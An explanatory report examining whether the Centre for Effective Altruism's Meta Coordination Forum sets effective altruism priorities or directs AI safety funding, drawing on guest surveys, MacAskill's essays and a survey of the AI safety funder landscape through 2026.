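CEA could easily let community builders elect a guest or two, which would bring in someone it hadn't chosen. But an elected guest would have no control over the other guests' budgets. Boards and funders control those, and in 2023 CEA took advice on the guest list from two grantmakers at Open Philanthropy.

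## Does the meeting set priorities or direct AI funding?

There is fairly good evidence that conversations at the meeting affect what people decide later, mostly in small ways. Evidence is weak or missing for three other things "steering" could mean: guests making decisions there that bind their organisations, funders handing out grants there, and CEA's published surveys of the guests changing what the rest of the movement thinks.

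### Decisions at the meeting

*Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* is CEA's fullest account of how much the event matters. The organisers described many guests as important decision-makers and thought they could usefully discuss how to divide resources. They expected the discussions to affect what guests did, and warned that the event might entrench the guests' roles. But they also wrote that each guest would make their own decisions, and that the meeting covered only meta work, not choices within a cause such as AI safety. CEA has an interest in playing the event down, as the organisers admitted, so these denials need support from other sources.

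In a footnote to the same announcement, the organisers wrote that they expected "decisions made at the event" to have an impact over months, and the relationships formed there to matter for years. That is hard to reconcile with Habryka's impression that basically no decisions get made, unless the organisers meant decisions that guests made separately about their own work. The session for assigning owners to projects was an obvious place for such decisions, though CEA never published the project list.

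William MacAskill's essay *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023) gives CEA some support. MacAskill called EA a "do-ocracy", in which people who want something to exist ask others for feedback and then build it. He wrote that nobody was in charge of the whole movement and that things often failed to happen simply because nobody had tried. He mentioned the Coordination Forum only briefly, as a yearly meeting of about 30 senior or core people.

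But MacAskill's essay also shows how few people held power. He estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about 70% of the money for building the EA movement, and thought anyone who wanted $1 million a year or more for a movement-building project probably needed its support. He named 17 senior figures, including himself, who had all worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures, which was then CEA's parent charity. At least ten of the 17 were on the guest list for the 2023 meeting.

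One commenter replied that MacAskill had described a highly centralised movement while calling it only moderately centralised. The commenter was right about money, but centralised funding doesn't make the meeting a governing body. MacAskill wrote that the senior figures were in fairly regular contact anyway, so they could agree on a plan without a retreat and would keep their power if CEA stopped holding one. No guest appears to have described a vote or a joint commitment at any of the meetings.

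### What guests do afterwards

CEA acknowledged in 2020 that guests change their plans after talking to one another. The most specific example from 2019 is a modest one, from a guest who worked at 80,000 Hours and wrote that they now took more care to thank people for their work when giving career advice.

The 2024 meeting focused more on money. Rodriguez and colleagues explained that CEA chose brand and funding as themes partly because guests had named them as two of the community's biggest challenges. In *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, CEA reported that over 90% of the guests who answered its feedback survey understood the funding landscape better afterwards. It also listed new funding leads, which are possible sources of money rather than grants, among the first concrete results. CEA did not say how many leads there were, who the funders were or whether any of the money was for AI.

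Even so, leads are valuable to the people who get them. In a Rethink Priorities survey of the guests, the organisations at the meeting said they could productively use another $86 million between them over the next year. The head of Open Philanthropy was on the guest list. An organisation that needs money has an advantage if its director can spend a few days with a major funder, even if the funder promises nothing.

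The organisers acknowledged that it was hard to produce concrete plans for complex problems so quickly. One said the meeting had made valuable progress but that this would be hard to show until more of the projects had played out. A year later, MacAskill wrote that there had been a lot of talk about improving EA's brand but few results. He did not mention the 2024 meeting, but if he was right, making brand one of its two themes had not achieved much.

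MacAskill made that complaint in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for the 2025 meeting. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. MacAskill wanted EA to take on problems beyond conventional AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. He suggested that these newer areas should make up at least 30% of what EA courses teach, and that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on them for now, rising to 30% or more.

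Senior people saw MacAskill's argument before the public did. He thanked everyone at the meeting and named several people, including Zach Robinson, the head of CEA. But anyone could criticize the post once he published it in October 2025. Wei Dai, who started out in cryptography research, doubted that some of these problems could be solved without pausing AI development for decades. He worried that people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions would make it harder to build support for a pause.

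MacAskill replied that short delays were the most valuable. He argued that stretching a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to 20, and would be much easier. Dai answered that if several problems all had to be solved, solving only some might achieve little. Another commenter, who worked on some of the topics MacAskill had listed, feared that a rush of people trained to think in utilitarian terms would distort the research. Someone else was angry that MacAskill still had so much influence after FTX when ordinary members couldn't cast even a token vote.

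The post may yet affect where money goes. One person who joined the discussion late was considering starting a grant programme on related philosophical questions, and asked Dai what to fund. That conversation took place on a public website. Some of what MacAskill recommended had begun before he published. He noted that 80,000 Hours had already moved significantly in this direction, and that BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, had added AI-enabled coups to a reading list.

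Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, wrote a memo for the same meeting. Koehler argued that the web team, as part of its work on making AI go well, should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the movement, and that other AI-focused organisations might do the same. Koehler wrote that this view was already helping to shape the team's strategy. The memo was published with anonymous comments from others at the meeting, a rare record of how guests responded to one another. One agreed that EA was closer than anything else to the movement that AI needed, and thought it was too late to build a new one. Koehler's case for EA was partly moral, but another commenter didn't think of EA in especially moral terms. Koehler seems to have brought an existing strategy to the meeting for criticism, rather than leaving with a new one.

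### What the surveys measured

In surveys, CEA asked guests how EA should divide its resources over the next five years. In 2019 and 2023, the average answers favoured work on the long-term future. In 2024, guests favoured a roughly even split between long-term and near-term causes, though they gave AI a larger share than any other single cause.

| Survey | Who answered | What they divided up | Average answers |
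|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 of 56 people who received it | All resources, including those for meta work | 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to near-term causes, 20.3% to meta work |
| 2023 | 41 of 45 invitees, 38 of whom answered this question | Resources by the goal they serve, with meta work in a separate question | 65% to existential risk, including 47% to AI |
| 2024 | 25 of 39 guests | Resources by broad area, then money by specific cause | 45.2% to longtermist causes, 46.4% to near-term causes; 26.8% of money to AI |

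These figures don't show a rise and then a fall. In 2019, guests set aside about a fifth of the total for meta work, and without that the long-term share would have been about 70%. The nearest equivalent in 2023 is 74%, including the 9% that guests gave to other work on the long-term future. The 2024 question used different categories again, and CEA had picked that year's guests because they could be useful on brand and funding. Rethink Priorities found that guests gave AI safety a similar share in 2019 and 2024.

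Rethink Priorities asked guests about the same set of AI statements in 2023 and 2024, and found one statistically significant change. Guests in 2024 agreed less that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas. Average agreement fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but Rethink Priorities cautioned that the change in guests might explain it.

Guests also disagreed a lot about AI, which the averages don't show. If CEA was using the meeting to get everyone behind AI, it had not succeeded. In 2024, guests' answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. One guest in 2019 worried that EA was betting too much on AI, which might turn out to be "a damp squib", and others feared that the field was getting too much money. In 2023, three guests were concerned that resources were shifting too far towards AI safety, while another thought EA hadn't reacted enough to progress in AI.

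The surveys also can't show whether the meeting changed anyone's mind. CEA collected almost all of the 2019 answers before the event, and most of the 2023 answers in early August, more than a month before that year's meeting. In 2024, guests had 30 minutes during the meeting to fill in the whole questionnaire. Nobody seems to have published answers from the same guests before and after a meeting. CEA also warned in 2023 that the group was not expert at dividing resources between causes and that readers shouldn't put much weight on the group's answers.

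Readers might still have treated the results as instructions. Dalton conceded in 2019 that CEA's write-up had presented the answers as the priorities of "EA leaders", which readers would probably think they should move towards. In the same comment, Dalton admitted that CEA had pushed longtermism in underhand ways. The example was an EA handbook that Dalton had published without consulting enough researchers outside longtermism. It appeared to represent the whole of EA but probably gave too much space to AI safety. This is good evidence that CEA had tilted the movement's reading towards AI, though through the handbook rather than the meeting.

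The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants for meta work, gave a similar warning when it recommended the grant for the 2024 survey. It said readers might defer too much to the results without asking whether they applied to their own situation.

Whether readers deferred is harder to establish. In *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the 2019 answers with a community survey of about 2,500 people. He found that the guests' priorities differed from those of the whole sample but resembled those of its more engaged half. That could mean that engaged members follow the leaders, or that CEA invites engaged people, who have read the same books and worked at the same organisations.

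*EA Survey cause prioritization* summarises a later community survey in which respondents gave an average of 23.2% to AI risks, close to the guests' 26.8% in 2024. But they gave 29.7% to global health, compared with the guests' 15.7%. The guests had more categories to choose from, which may explain part of that gap. Still, if CEA's surveys had been moving the community towards the guests' views, the difference on global health would probably be smaller.

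### Whose lead the guests follow

The most direct evidence about who influences priorities is a short anonymous survey that CEA ran alongside the main one in 2023. Invitees rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with only 2.1 for deference to CEA.

The gap is large, and anonymity made it easier for people to admit that they followed a funder. The gap fits MacAskill's estimate of how much movement-building money came from Open Philanthropy, and the worry three guests raised in the main survey that EA was relying too much on this one funder. Going by these answers, Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the guests' work, had much more influence over their priorities than the organisation that ran the meeting.

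But only 23 of the 45 invitees responded, and those who did may have been unusually concerned about the subject. The average for Open Philanthropy is just above the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied widely. Some invitees worked at Open Philanthropy or CEA, and CEA did not say whether it counted their answers about their own employer. "Deference" might mean obeying a funder, trusting its research or planning around what it will fund.

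CEA also didn't ask where the influence came from. An organisation might follow Open Philanthropy because of the terms of a grant or because of a conversation at the Coordination Forum. If the meeting does steer its guests, the scores suggest that it does so mainly by letting them learn what Open Philanthropy thinks, which is a real form of influence. But in this survey CEA asked about organisations' priorities in general, not about AI or who receives grants.

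### Who decides on AI safety grants

MacAskill's 70% figure for Open Philanthropy's share of funding applies to building the EA movement, not to AI safety. The AI safety field has grown a great deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from EA alone in 2019. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Redwood Research alone had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

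Coefficient Giving is still a major funder, but its exact share is unknown. It gave away about $1 billion across all causes in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, includes only Coefficient Giving's public AI grants because it had no figure for the private ones.

Other funders have become substantial too. According to the same *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in grants in 2025, over twice the previous year's total. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give $20–40 million. One large recipient, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, named Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

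These funders choose recipients in different ways. SFF uses expert panels and regranters, who distribute money on a funder's behalf. It recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the money went to AI. Coefficient Giving has a public call, *Project Tailwind*, for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered about $10 million in Astralis's open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. They expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and expected to make final decisions within eight weeks.

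An open call doesn't rule out private influence. Grantmakers decide what to ask for and whom to believe, and knowing an applicant may affect both. The 2023 guest list included at least four people from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: Alexander Berger, Claire Zabel, James Snowden and Lewis Bollard. The organization is also expanding its work advising other major philanthropists, and appointed Joe Huston to lead that work in October 2026, according to Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Its staff's opinions may therefore come to affect more money than it gives away itself. But there is no public evidence that anyone has awarded, promised or refused an AI safety grant at the Coordination Forum.

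The next large donors may be people who made their money in AI. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of AI safety funding would come after AI companies listed on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by late November, when Austin Chen published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). These donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but much of their wealth would fall if AI companies lost value. Chen suspected that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn, another large AI safety donor, were heavily exposed to the same risk.

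Chen had written those questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026, where a discussion of AI grants would fit better than at a meeting about EA's brand. CEA also has its Summit on Existential Security, which deals more with direct work. Amy Labenz announced it on the EA Forum in January 2023. It is a better candidate than the Coordination Forum for a private CEA event that shapes AI safety work, although there is no public evidence that funders allocate grants there either.
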